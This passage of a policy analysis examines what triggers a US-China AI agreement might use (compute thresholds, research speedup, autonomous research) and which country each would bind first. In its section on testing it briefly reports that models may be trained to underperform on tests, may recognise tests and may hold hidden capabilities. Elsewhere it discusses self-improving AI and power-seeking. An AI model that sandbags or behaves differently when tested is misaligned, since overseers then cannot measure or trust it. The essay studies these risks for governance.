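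Anthropic has tested something close to this ability. It selected 129 moments when its researchers had gone in an unhelpful direction and asked several Claude models what they would have done next. Another Claude model judged the suggestions, knowing how each session had turned out. It preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. On 127 other moments when the human's choice was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

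AI can also lengthen the queue of experiments waiting for chips. Anthropic says its staff now produce far more ideas than the company can pursue, and many ideas in AI research must be tested by running an experiment. AI assistants themselves use chips that could otherwise run experiments. On present evidence, AI is better at carrying out experiments than at choosing which ones to run, so a chip shortage would probably delay China's crossing of the trigger threshold for some time. The shortage is less likely to keep China below the threshold permanently, because AI is also getting better at choosing experiments.

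### Two countries, two baselines

Research speedup compares a country's pace with AI to its own pace without AI, so a country can cross the trigger while it is behind. Suppose an American laboratory would double its algorithmic efficiency in 12 months without AI and does so in 8 with it, a speedup of 1.5. A Chinese laboratory would need 24 months without AI and needs 10 with it, a speedup of 2.4. A trigger at 2 would bind only the Chinese laboratory, even though it started behind and is still improving more slowly than the American one.

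The follower could show a larger speedup than the leader if AI helps less experienced researchers more, or if it substitutes for skills the leader already had. The choice of what to count can also raise the follower's ratio. Suppose Chinese compute grew threefold a year and American compute fivefold. On the wider count, which includes both compute growth and efficiency gains, doubling the pace of efficiency gains would produce a speedup of 1.5 in China and 1.4 in the United States, because efficiency already makes up a larger share of China's progress.

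Inferring research speedup from the pace of progress is also unreliable because methods and model outputs diffuse from the leader to the follower. When American progress accelerates, Chinese developers have more to copy, and their own models improve faster some months later. An inspector using this method would see an acceleration in China even if Chinese laboratories used no AI in their research.

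The unaided rate also changes over time. Ideas become harder to find, so the same researchers working without AI would make slower progress each year. A laboratory's speedup could therefore rise even if its pace stayed the same. If it dismissed most of its researchers and let AI do the work, the unaided rate would approach zero and the ratio of actual to unaided progress would become meaningless.

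A fixed historical baseline avoids some of this. Anthropic's safety policy, as Cotra describes it, compares progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. An inspector can look up a past rate in the records but can only estimate what the current rate would be without AI. However, a young laboratory may have no such period to use, and one that had an unusually good year before AI arrived would have a higher threshold to reach.

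### Who could check

METR had far better access than a foreign inspector could expect, and the public still cannot check its conclusions. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, with the aim of "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Under an agreement between the United States and China, the inspectors might report to those other developers' own government. Most of the records needed to prove a speedup are ones a rival would want to copy: which experiments worked, how much compute they took and how good the next model is.

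Published models are a poor substitute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looks only at Anthropic's public models can argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. The unreleased models show continuing acceleration much more clearly. A company could therefore lower its apparent speedup by keeping its best models to itself. Inspectors could test the models directly, including their time horizons, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

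A company can also report a low figure without lying. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report that described AI's effect on the pace of its research as significant but still short of a doubling. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that a private version of the report put the central estimate just below 2 and called a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the public wording was defensible. If legal obligations had begun at 2, the company would have had a much stronger reason to prefer that wording, as would a Chinese company in the same position.

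American companies face some pressure in the other direction. According to Cotra, Anthropic told investors in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Investor filings, outside assessments and staff who talk make it easier to notice when an American company crosses a threshold. If Chinese laboratories disclose less, the recorded time between the American and Chinese crossings will be longer than the actual time.

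Negotiators could avoid guessing at causes by counting the whole acceleration, whatever produced it. Anthropic's figure would then be 1.9 instead of 1.6 or 1.7, and the trigger would sometimes bind a laboratory that had only found a good new training method. Negotiators could instead watch a public contest such as the NanoGPT speedrun, in which people compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR has sorted the human and AI contributions to it. Inspectors from both countries could see the same results, but a contest on a small model may reveal little about work on the largest ones.

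Whatever the method, an agreement would need a rule for uncertain results. If a country crosses the threshold when the central estimate reaches 2, Anthropic's 1.9 is just below it. If the lower end of the 95% interval must reach 2, the central estimate would have to rise to about 2.5, assuming the interval keeps its present proportions. The stricter standard would protect companies from false alarms, but it would also reward bad record-keeping, because a laboratory with patchy data has a wider interval and would cross later.

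## Which country would a trigger on demonstrated autonomous research bind first?

A trigger on demonstrated autonomous research would probably bind the United States first and China three to seven months later, judging by the models the public can use. American laboratories also have stronger unreleased models, which could stretch the gap to about ten months. Either gap is much shorter than the 22 months for a compute trigger. But China might appear to reach the trigger first, because an American laboratory can pass the test in private, while anyone can test a Chinese model that is free to download.

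### What would count as a demonstration

The simplest demonstration is a set of benchmark tasks that a computer can score. Examiners might give an AI system a slow training program and a few hours on eight chips, then measure how much faster the system makes it. For a harder test, they could set a problem with no single right answer, such as how to test models for a new danger, and have experts judge the result. The most convincing demonstration would be a whole research project, in which the system chooses an idea, runs the experiments, discards what fails and trains a better model than the one it started from.

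Real work is harder for AI than most benchmarks. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe how Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Epoch AI concluded that the models could "not yet" automate the organisation.

The rules for passing matter as much as the tasks. Suppose a system succeeds at a research task half the time. If the test requires at least one success in five attempts, the system has a 97% chance of passing. If the test requires at least four, the chance is 19%. Even a system that succeeds only 20% of the time has a 67% chance of passing when one success is enough.

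Negotiators would also have to define what counts as human help. If restarting a crashed job counts, a developer could avoid the trigger indefinitely by keeping an engineer involved. But a system could qualify as autonomous while people did the most important thinking if the definition leaves out advice about which experiment to run next.

### The thresholds companies already have

Several developers have written thresholds for automated AI research into their safety policies. In China, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing, have published a joint framework that covers the same risk. Developers revise these documents often, so the table gives a date for each threshold.

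| Policy | What crosses the line |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2025 | AI can do all the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Progress is twice as fast as before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI |
| OpenAI, April 2025, "high" | AI helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would |
| OpenAI, April 2025, "critical" | AI is a superhuman research scientist, or delivers a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |
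| Google DeepMind, 2025 | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, July 2025 | A yellow line gives early warning of uncontrolled AI research, and a red line marks intolerable risk |

Only some of these thresholds are for autonomous research. Anthropic's earlier threshold described a job that an examiner could assign, but its current one describes a rate of progress, so it is a threshold for research speedup. Either kind of evidence can meet OpenAI's critical threshold.

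Anthropic's recent experience shows how hard it is to tell when a company has crossed such a threshold. Anthropic's threshold covers both acceleration that it observes and acceleration that it only expects, as Cotra explains. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on November 10, 2026, that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". A day earlier, the company had concluded, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not itself meet the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), however, finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had on July 15 were already past the company's early warning threshold.

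An inspector could therefore decide that the United States crossed the threshold in mid-July, crossed it on November 10 or has not crossed it yet. The first two dates are almost four months apart, longer than some estimates of China's whole lag. An agreement that counted expectations could also bind a country on the basis of a forecast, which its rival could not check.

The date of a crossing is at least as uncertain under the Chinese frameworks. The Shanghai researchers published tests alongside their framework in 2025, and no model they examined had reached even the yellow line for AI research. TC260, the national standards committee, warned in its first framework in 2024 of AI that acquires outside resources, copies itself and seeks power, but it set no test for the ability to do research.

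At least one major Chinese developer is also aiming for self-improving AI, the ability the trigger would measure. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described three stages on the way to superintelligence, the last of which is AI that improves itself. Negotiators can't tell from his description how close Alibaba is to building it.

### A red line that scientists from both countries drew

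The Beijing statement of 2024 came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. Its first red line was that no AI system should be able to improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. The weakness of this as a trigger is that a laboratory where AI does all the research could comply by having someone approve each training run, whether or not that person understood it.

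Researchers from Redwood Research, the Safe AI Forum, Shanghai AI Laboratory, Tsinghua University, Fudan University and other institutions tried to make the idea more precise. Their paper, *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025), proposes two thresholds that came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants.

A developer reaches the first threshold when AI agents automate most of its research and engineering. The test is whether the developer would lose more productivity by giving up AI agents than by dismissing half of its software engineers and researchers. If AI multiplies each person's work by u, giving up AI reduces the developer's total research work from u to 1, while dismissing half the staff reduces it to u/2. Giving up AI is the larger loss once u exceeds 2.

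The number of chips does not affect this comparison, because the laboratory has the same chips in both cases. A shortage of chips can keep China below a research speedup of 3, but it would not keep a Chinese laboratory below this threshold if its models were good enough. Anthropic may already be above the threshold, though Kwa's estimate of 2.8 for last spring is higher than some others.

A developer reaches the second threshold when AI agents can quickly (for example, within a year) improve AI to the point where it could disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. The agents must need help from at most a handful of people with generic technical skills, and less than 100 times the training compute of a frontier developer.

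If Grok 4 is the frontier, that compute limit is 5 × 10^28 FLOP, which about 1.6 million H100s could supply in a year. That is around a seventh of the estimated American stock of AI chips at the start of 2026 and most of the Chinese stock. But the definition covers what the agents could do with that much compute, whether or not their developer has it. A Chinese laboratory could therefore cross the threshold without enough compute to carry out the improvement.

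Clymer and colleagues call their thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action". They recommend that developers tell their home governments about catastrophic risks from AI-accelerated research, but they do not ask the US or Chinese government to tell the other. They also warn that most of the necessary safety practices take more than two years to prepare. If an agreement required laboratories to begin preparing only after they crossed a threshold, most of those practices would not be ready until more than two years later.

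### What METR measured in November

The best public evidence about autonomous work is METR's 50% time horizon, which was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues found that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They also found that horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on coding and optimisation.

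The models were much weaker where success depended on judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is probably because reinforcement learning works best when software can check the answer, and it is much harder to check quickly whether a research direction is good. A trigger based on coding tasks could therefore take effect while people still made the important decisions, and one based on judgment could take effect much later.

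The next table assumes that American public models start at 27 hours, that the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months in both countries, and that China is three to seven months behind.

| Trigger level | US crosses after | China crosses after |
|---|---|---|
| 40 hours, a working week | 2 months | 5 to 9 months |
| 170 hours, a working month | 10 months | 13 to 17 months |
| 2,000 hours, a working year | 22 months | 25 to 29 months |

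The first American date agrees well with the 2025 workshop paper's projection, based on the trend at the time, that agents might manage a week's software work by early 2027.

The longer tasks are difficult to test. To know that a task takes a year, someone has to do it or estimate how long it would take. At the $150 an hour that METR paid developers in its first productivity trial, one year-long attempt would cost $300,000, and a reliable test needs several people working on many tasks. Negotiators who wanted a trigger at that level would have to commission the test long before they needed it.

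Estimates of the horizon are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the figures to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is a little over four months of progress at the present pace. Such an error would shift both countries' crossings equally if they used the same tasks, but if each country tested its own models on its own tasks, an error in one test could reverse a three-month lead.

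The binding-gap formula also assumes that each doubling of the time horizon is about equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, checked this with 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, so models passed through that range quickly. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling of the time people need. Any plausible trigger lies well above 30 minutes, where the assumption works better.

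A bigger objection is that benchmark horizons overstate what AI does inside companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data from OpenAI and Google on their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months at the rate METR measured. The delay could be longer, because Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon has grown much more slowly than the extrapolations.

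An agreement that used real research tasks would therefore take effect a year and a half or more after one that used benchmarks. Slower growth in the horizon would also widen the gap between the countries. If the horizon doubled every seven months instead of every 3.6, China would trail by seven months for each doubling it is behind.

### How far behind China is

Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models, so the lag of the best open-weight models is a convenient measure of China's position. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) finds when a publicly available proprietary model first matched each open-weight model's score on a common index. On December 3, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind.

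For a trigger, the lag on that date matters less than the time between the two crossings. Claude Fable 5.1 reached Kimi's score 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported on October 23 that customers could use Kimi over the internet that day. A trigger set at exactly Kimi's score would have had a binding gap of 64 days if Kimi's crossing were dated by the publication of its weights, or 52 days if dated by its first public use. If the trigger had been set slightly higher, so that Fable passed and Kimi fell just short, the gap would already be over 93 days and still growing.

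K3.1 Pro did better on a different index from the same testing company, where Willison notes that it scored above Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4, and below only Claude Opus 5.5. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, had earlier estimated that China's open-weight models were four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

The lag in cybersecurity is longer. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier. That estimate dates from October, before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights, so the gap may have narrowed since.

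The cybersecurity figure is probably the better guide to autonomous research. Finding and exploiting a software flaw takes long stretches of coding, failed experiments and changes of plan, so it is closer to research engineering than answering exam questions is. The figure also matches China's average lag of seven months on Epoch AI's general index since 2023. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

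A three-month lag shortens a model's time horizon by a factor of about 1.8, and a seven-month lag shortens it by a factor of almost 4. If the best American public model can do 27-hour tasks, the best Chinese one should manage tasks of somewhere between 7 and 15 hours.

### What the laboratories have not released

All of these estimates compare public models. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. The true gap is

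binding gap = public lag + American private lead − Chinese private lead

where a private lead is the time between a laboratory having a model and the public getting it. If American companies keep their best models private for three months and Chinese companies release theirs at once, a public lag of three to seven months becomes six to ten.

The American lead in unreleased models may be growing. Parekh reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) already covers a model called "Model 2". If other American companies also withheld their best models, Chinese models would seem to catch up even if the real gap stayed the same.

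Chinese laboratories have private models too, and K3.1 Pro was in use for 12 days before its weights were released. But they have commercial reasons to publish weights. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot had to stop taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July because it lacked the computing capacity to serve more subscribers. Once the weights are public, other organisations can run the model on their own chips, so Moonshot can gain users it could not have served itself.

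This difference could reverse the order in which the countries appear to cross the threshold. Suppose that in January an American laboratory builds a model that would pass the test and tells nobody. In June a Chinese developer publishes the weights of an equally good model, and testers around the world show within weeks that it passes. Under individual activation, China would have obligations and the United States would have none until someone discovered the American model. A Chinese developer that foresaw this would have good reason to stop publishing weights.

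Differences in disclosure could also make the United States the first country recorded as bound, even if a Chinese laboratory had crossed the threshold earlier. No Chinese company has made a declaration like Anthropic's of November 10.

### The tester's effort and the developer's candour

A failed test shows only that the examiners did not get the system to succeed with the time and tools they had. Better software around the model, more computing power or more attempts can raise its score without changing its weights. If extra effort doubles the measured time horizon, the date at which the model crosses the threshold moves 3.6 months earlier, which is more than China's lag on general tests. A government that tested its rival's models thoroughly and its own only briefly could easily misjudge which country crossed first.

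Outsiders can put this extra effort into open-weight models, because they can keep testing them for years and train them further for the task. A model that fails in June may pass in September because someone has found a better way to use it. The agreement would have to specify whether the country crossed the threshold when the developer published the model or when somebody first made it pass. The publication date is more accurate, but using it would put a country in breach of duties it did not know it had.

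The developer of a closed model decides which version examiners see, how much computing power they get and whether they learn about a stronger model still in training. It could also train a model to do badly on the test, or put little work into preparing the model for it. Even an honest developer may be mistaken about its own system. Anthropic's risk report lists among its limitations that the company's models might have stronger hidden capabilities, and might recognise tests more often, than the company believes.

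METR's work at Anthropic offers a partial remedy. Anthropic could redact any confidential information, but METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and to say whether a finding depended significantly on the redacted material. Inspectors under an agreement could have the same right, so that each government would at least know which conclusions it was taking on trust. Both governments could also require the same test conditions, including budget and number of attempts, and let experts from the other country prepare the model. But a laboratory would be reluctant to give a rival's experts access to its best unreleased system.

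### A wait after each jump in capability

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes an American law that includes a different kind of trigger. The obligation would begin again each time a laboratory trained a much stronger model, rather than taking effect once at a fixed level.

Amodei treats AI's role in AI research as a spectrum. It runs from AI writing code that filters training data to models building their successors, which then build their own, without any human intervention or understanding. He thinks AI cannot yet do the latter but may be able to soon, and that no company should allow it. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the full passage.

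He suggests separating the two with a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially. During the wait, a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" could not "be used to enhance the capabilities of future frontier AI models". The rule restricts what the laboratory does with the model, and a model could trigger it without having shown it can do research alone.

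Anthropic is trying a shorter version. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to make future models more capable, though staff may use it for safety and security work. Amodei says the delay could grow over time (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026).

Häggström considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He calculates that if six more generations of models lead to a system nobody can control, the waits would add only 84 days in total. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months by the same arithmetic. Both totals assume that no progress happens during a wait, which overstates the delay because the laboratory would still have its staff and its previous model.

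In an agreement with China, the effect would depend on what counts as a jump. If a jump means beating the best model in the world, only the leader would ever have to wait. Kimi K3.1 Pro would not have triggered the rule, because American models already had its abilities, so Moonshot could have used it for research at once. If a jump means beating the laboratory's own previous model, Moonshot would have to wait too. Either country could then be bound first, depending on whose laboratory next finished a much better model.

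A laboratory could also try to avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps. If the rule applied only when a model doubled its predecessor's time horizon, three successive models that each lengthened it by 26% would about double it without triggering the rule. Measuring each model against the last one that waited would close this loophole. Inspectors would still have to see how the laboratory used its models internally, since test scores cannot show whether staff used a model to design the next one.

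## What does the country that is bound first lose?

The loss depends on what the agreement requires. A country that only has to report its research keeps its lead, but one that has to stop improving its models loses it when its rival catches up, which might take China six to 12 months. Under individual activation, in which each country is bound only when it reaches the trigger itself, a training-compute trigger at 10^27 FLOP would leave China free for 22 months after the United States had to stop, long enough for China to overtake it. A trigger on autonomous research would bind China at about the time it caught up.

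A reporting requirement also puts the country bound first at a disadvantage. If its reports reveal which methods worked, its rival can copy them, and the rival doesn't have to report until it reaches the trigger too. But the first country's laboratories can keep working, so the time between the two countries being bound matters far less than it would if the laboratories had to stop.

### How fast a follower catches a leader that stops

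Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates how long a leader could halt before a follower drew level. The follower advances in two ways:

follower's monthly progress = own research + δ × gap

The first term, own research, depends on the follower's computing power and on how much its AI helps. The second term, diffusion, is the spread of methods and model outputs from the leader. Each month, diffusion closes a fixed share, δ, of the remaining gap, so it contributes less as the follower gets closer.

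Suppose both countries advance one unit a month and China is six units behind. Of China's monthly unit, 0.2 comes from its own research and 0.8 from diffusion, which makes δ about 13%. The United States then stops. When the gap has shrunk to three units, diffusion supplies only 0.4, and China advances 0.6 units a month. Just before it draws level it has almost nothing left to copy and advances only 0.2. If own research stays constant, the catch-up time is

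ln(1 + u)/δ

where u is diffusion divided by own research at the moment of the halt. Here u is 4 and the answer is 12 months, twice the original lag.

Gan's full calibration gives nearly the same result. A follower six months behind gets 81% of its initial progress from diffusion and needs 12 months to catch a halted leader. Gan took both the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's judgments in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The 81% is the amount of diffusion that would make both true, and nobody has measured it. Gan also assumes that compute doubles every six months in both countries, and that four times the research compute only doubles the pace of research.

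Other assumptions give shorter times. Gan keeps the six-month lag and replaces diffusion with stronger research by the follower:

| Diffusion's share of the follower's progress | Follower's own research pace, relative to the leader's at equal capability | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 13% | 12.0 months |
| 61% | 27% | 9.1 months |
| 41% | 42% | 7.6 months |
| none | 71% | 6.0 months |
| none | 100% (equal compute) | 4.4 months |

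In the last case, the follower takes 4.4 months to make the progress that took the leader six, because it has today's compute and the leader had less.

China probably belongs in the middle of the table. The research pace in the first row corresponds to 1.7% of the leader's compute, and China has much more than that. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage in AI compute at nine to one nationally, and at about 3.5 to one between a leading American laboratory and its Chinese counterpart. Under Gan's assumption about diminishing returns, a ninth of the compute gives a third of the research pace, and 1/3.5 of it gives a little over half. The catch-up time would then be between six and nine months. It would be twelve months only if Chinese laboratories depended on American work much more heavily than one would expect from their compute.

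### Who is ahead when China becomes bound

The binding gap calculations so far assume that both countries keep going at full speed. If the trigger makes the United States stop, American progress no longer spreads to China, which changes some of the gaps.

**Training compute.** The size of Chinese training runs depends on chips and money, so an American halt would not much delay China in crossing the threshold. At 10^27 FLOP, the gap is still 22 months. If China took 12 months to catch up, it would overtake the United States ten months before it was bound itself. At 10^26 FLOP, the gap is ten months, which is slightly too short for China to overtake on Gan's main assumptions but long enough if it catches up in eight months.

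Under an **autonomous research** trigger, the follower becomes bound when it reaches the capability at which the leader stopped. China could not overtake the United States while legally unbound, provided that the test was accurate and the United States had stopped at the trigger level. But the gap between the two countries reaching the trigger would be longer than the three to seven months calculated for two countries at full speed. With 80% of Chinese progress coming from diffusion, catching a halted leader takes twice the original lag, or six to 14 months. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible lag at up to nine months, which would extend the catch-up time to as much as 18 months.

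**Research speedup** is the worst of the three triggers for a leader that has to stop. In the Amdahl calculation, a Chinese laboratory short of chips reaches a speedup of 2 only with a model about seven months ahead, at the usual rate of progress, of the one at which the United States stopped. It would have to develop that model through its own research, since there would be no newer American model to copy.

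The next table assumes that the United States stops completely and China starts six months behind. In one case, Chinese laboratories generate 20% of their progress themselves, as in the example above, and in the other they generate 60%. Both cases hold the pace of China's own research constant, so they overstate how long China would take to reach the speedup trigger.

| Trigger | China bound after, with 20% own research | China ahead before that for | China bound after, with 60% own research | China ahead before that for |
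|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 10 months | never | 10 months | 2 months |
| 10^27 FLOP | 22 months | 10 months | 22 months | 14 months |
| Speedup of 2 | 47 months | 35 months | 19 months | 12 months |
| Autonomous research | 12 months | never | 8 months | never |

If the Cobb-Douglas formula is right instead, and the same model gives the same speedup in any laboratory, the speedup trigger works like the autonomous research trigger.

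American laboratories also have unreleased models. If China's real lag, counting those models, were ten months and diffusion kept its 80% share, China would need about 20 months to catch up. It would then overtake the United States only two months before a 10^27 compute trigger bound it.

A cap on the size of training runs is milder than a complete stop. With compute frozen and algorithmic efficiency growing threefold a year, American effective compute would still grow at about 41% of its former pace on a logarithmic scale. That is faster than Chinese research alone would advance in the 20% case, so China would never overtake the United States. In the 60% case, China would overtake after about 17 months, five months before the 10^27 trigger bound it. A cap at 10^26, a fifth of the largest known American run, is much closer to a complete stop.

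### Slowing down instead of stopping

A leader that slows stays ahead as long as it advances at least as fast as the follower does through its own research. In the example with a six-unit gap, the United States could cut its pace by 80% without China ever overtaking it, but its lead would shrink. At half speed, the gap would settle at a little over two units. If the United States then halted, China could catch up in seven months instead of 12.

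In Gan's calibrated version of this result, the leader puts 50% of its compute into capability research at full speed, and it could cut this to 0.86% without ever losing the lead. If it cut the share to 0.5% and put a quarter of its compute into safety research, the follower would overtake it after about 20 months. The safe share is so low because the calibrated follower does so little research of its own. If the leader had 9 times the follower's compute, the same formula would require a share of 5.6%, and if it had 3.5 times, about 14%.

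In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) suggest capping research on new capabilities at 15% of each company's compute. They roughly estimate that doing so from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. A 15% share is just above the highest of the three thresholds, so the leader would stay ahead but might have little time to respond to a rival's surprise advance.

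Many obligations would set a country back by much less than their length suggests. In November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he called this "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project's modelling found that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, according to *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

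The estimate is small because Anthropic delayed only one training run. Its staff can keep looking for better methods with help from existing models, and the run can use whatever they find before it starts. The chips meant for the run can do other work in the meantime. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) calls this build-up of unused methods an algorithmic overhang, and therefore prefers rules that delay the use of a new model to rules that delay training. Anthropic may still lose six weeks of sales from the new model. A trigger that made the United States postpone single runs would therefore hurt companies commercially but reduce the national lead very little.

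A waiting period before a laboratory can use a new model for research has more effect, because it applies to every model and delays the use of the AI that does the research. Lifland projects that a 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and a wait of 60 to 90 days by about two months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same group's forecasting model and found that superintelligence would arrive 126 days later with a 60-day wait and 37 days later with a 14-day one. Häggström added up six 60-day waits to get a delay of a year, but the modelled delay is about a third of that because the laboratory keeps using its previous model, which is only slightly worse. An American company that waited alone would lose only part of a seven-month lead.

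### When a slower leader makes the world less safe

The country bound first accepts some loss of position in exchange for safety, and Gan finds that with some rules it would get neither. In this scenario, the period of rapid progress begins with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed it takes 18 months and carries a 75% probability of catastrophe from the leader's AI alone. Both numbers are assumptions. Gan then tests domestic rules on the leader while the follower races:

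| Rule on the leader | Global catastrophe probability if the danger ends when one country finishes | If both countries finish |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 99% |
| Monthly ceiling on risk | 97% | 99% |
| Research may use only older models | 87% | 97% |
| 5% of compute on capability research, 25% on safety | 41% | 86% |
| Complete stop for 12 months, with safety research | 29% | 94% |

If the leader has no rival, the risk ceiling lowers the probability from 75% to 65%, and the rule about older models lowers it to 68%. With a rival, both make things worse because they slow the leader mostly near the end, when its models are strongest. This gives the follower time to bring its own, less carefully developed AI to the same dangerous level. A fixed limit on research compute avoids most of this problem by spreading the delay over the whole period.

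The rule about older models resembles Amodei's waiting period, though Gan did not test a wait of 60 to 90 days. The comparison depends heavily on the first column's assumption that the winner can remove the danger from the other country's AI. Without that assumption, a 12-month American stop reduces the probability only from 99% to 94%. If only the United States were bound, it would then give up its lead for very little safety.

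### What could make the loss larger

A lead measured today may take less time to close later, because compute keeps growing during a pause. This matters most under joint activation, where both countries stop and the gap in capability stays the same. In Gan's calibration, a follower that secretly resumed work at the start would need 12 months to catch up, but one that resumed after a year would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7 months. This shrinking time to respond limits how long a mutual stop can last.

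Theft could remove the lead much faster. Parrack warns that China could take up most or all of it "overnight" by distilling American models, stealing their weights or copying algorithmic secrets. If China stole the best American model on the day the United States stopped, it would catch up immediately, but a compute trigger at 10^27 FLOP would still leave it unbound for 22 months. A trigger on autonomous research would be less vulnerable to theft because the stolen model would meet it, though inspectors would have to know that China had the model.

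Lifland and colleagues argue that restraint in the United States would slow China as well, since Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and steal. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) make a related point in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separating China's homegrown capabilities from those it gets from the United States. They count smuggled chips among the latter. In Gan's equation, though, smuggled chips count towards China's own research, and they would keep working after American laboratories stopped.

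Better security would lengthen the catch-up time, but not dramatically. Halving the rate of diffusion raises it from 12 to 14.9 months, and cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter raises it to 13.5. Anthropic, which would benefit commercially from tighter export controls and an end to distillation, is more optimistic. It has argued that closing the gaps in the controls and stopping distillation could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months.

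The most serious objection is that AI research may speed itself up, so that a lead of months becomes decisive. Gan's model includes some of this effect. With the same compute, research is ten times as fast at the end of the 18 months as at the start, and the second half of the progress takes only about three months. When the leader finishes, a rival six months behind has made less than a third of the progress. A country that had to stop just before those last three months would lose far more than one that stopped for the same length of time a year earlier. In China, *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026) also suggests that self-improving AI may be an important reason why American models have pulled ahead again, and that American companies are now trying to limit diffusion.

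However, a country that is overtaken can still recover. In one of Gan's simulations, the leader waits for 36 months and the follower passes it, but the leader still finishes first, in month 39.6, because its compute has kept growing and the follower has had nobody to copy since taking the lead. This result assumes the same weak follower as the 12-month catch-up time, and a China with a ninth of American compute would make much faster progress on its own than that follower. Even a temporary lead could be decisive if China used it for a cyberattack or some military purpose before American laboratories recovered.

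Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* disputes that anyone can win so completely. It points out that the most popular model among users of the coding tool Cursor changed nearly every month in 2025, and no laboratory stayed dominant for long. That is good evidence about competition for customers, but it comes from a time when AI contributed much less to AI research.

Parrack thinks the United States could tolerate losing its research lead because its larger advantage is in chips. If the two countries had equally good models, the United States could still run about nine times as many copies, in its economy and its armed forces. An obligation that stopped research but let companies run existing models would leave that advantage in place until China built or bought more chips.

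## Which metric would each government prefer?

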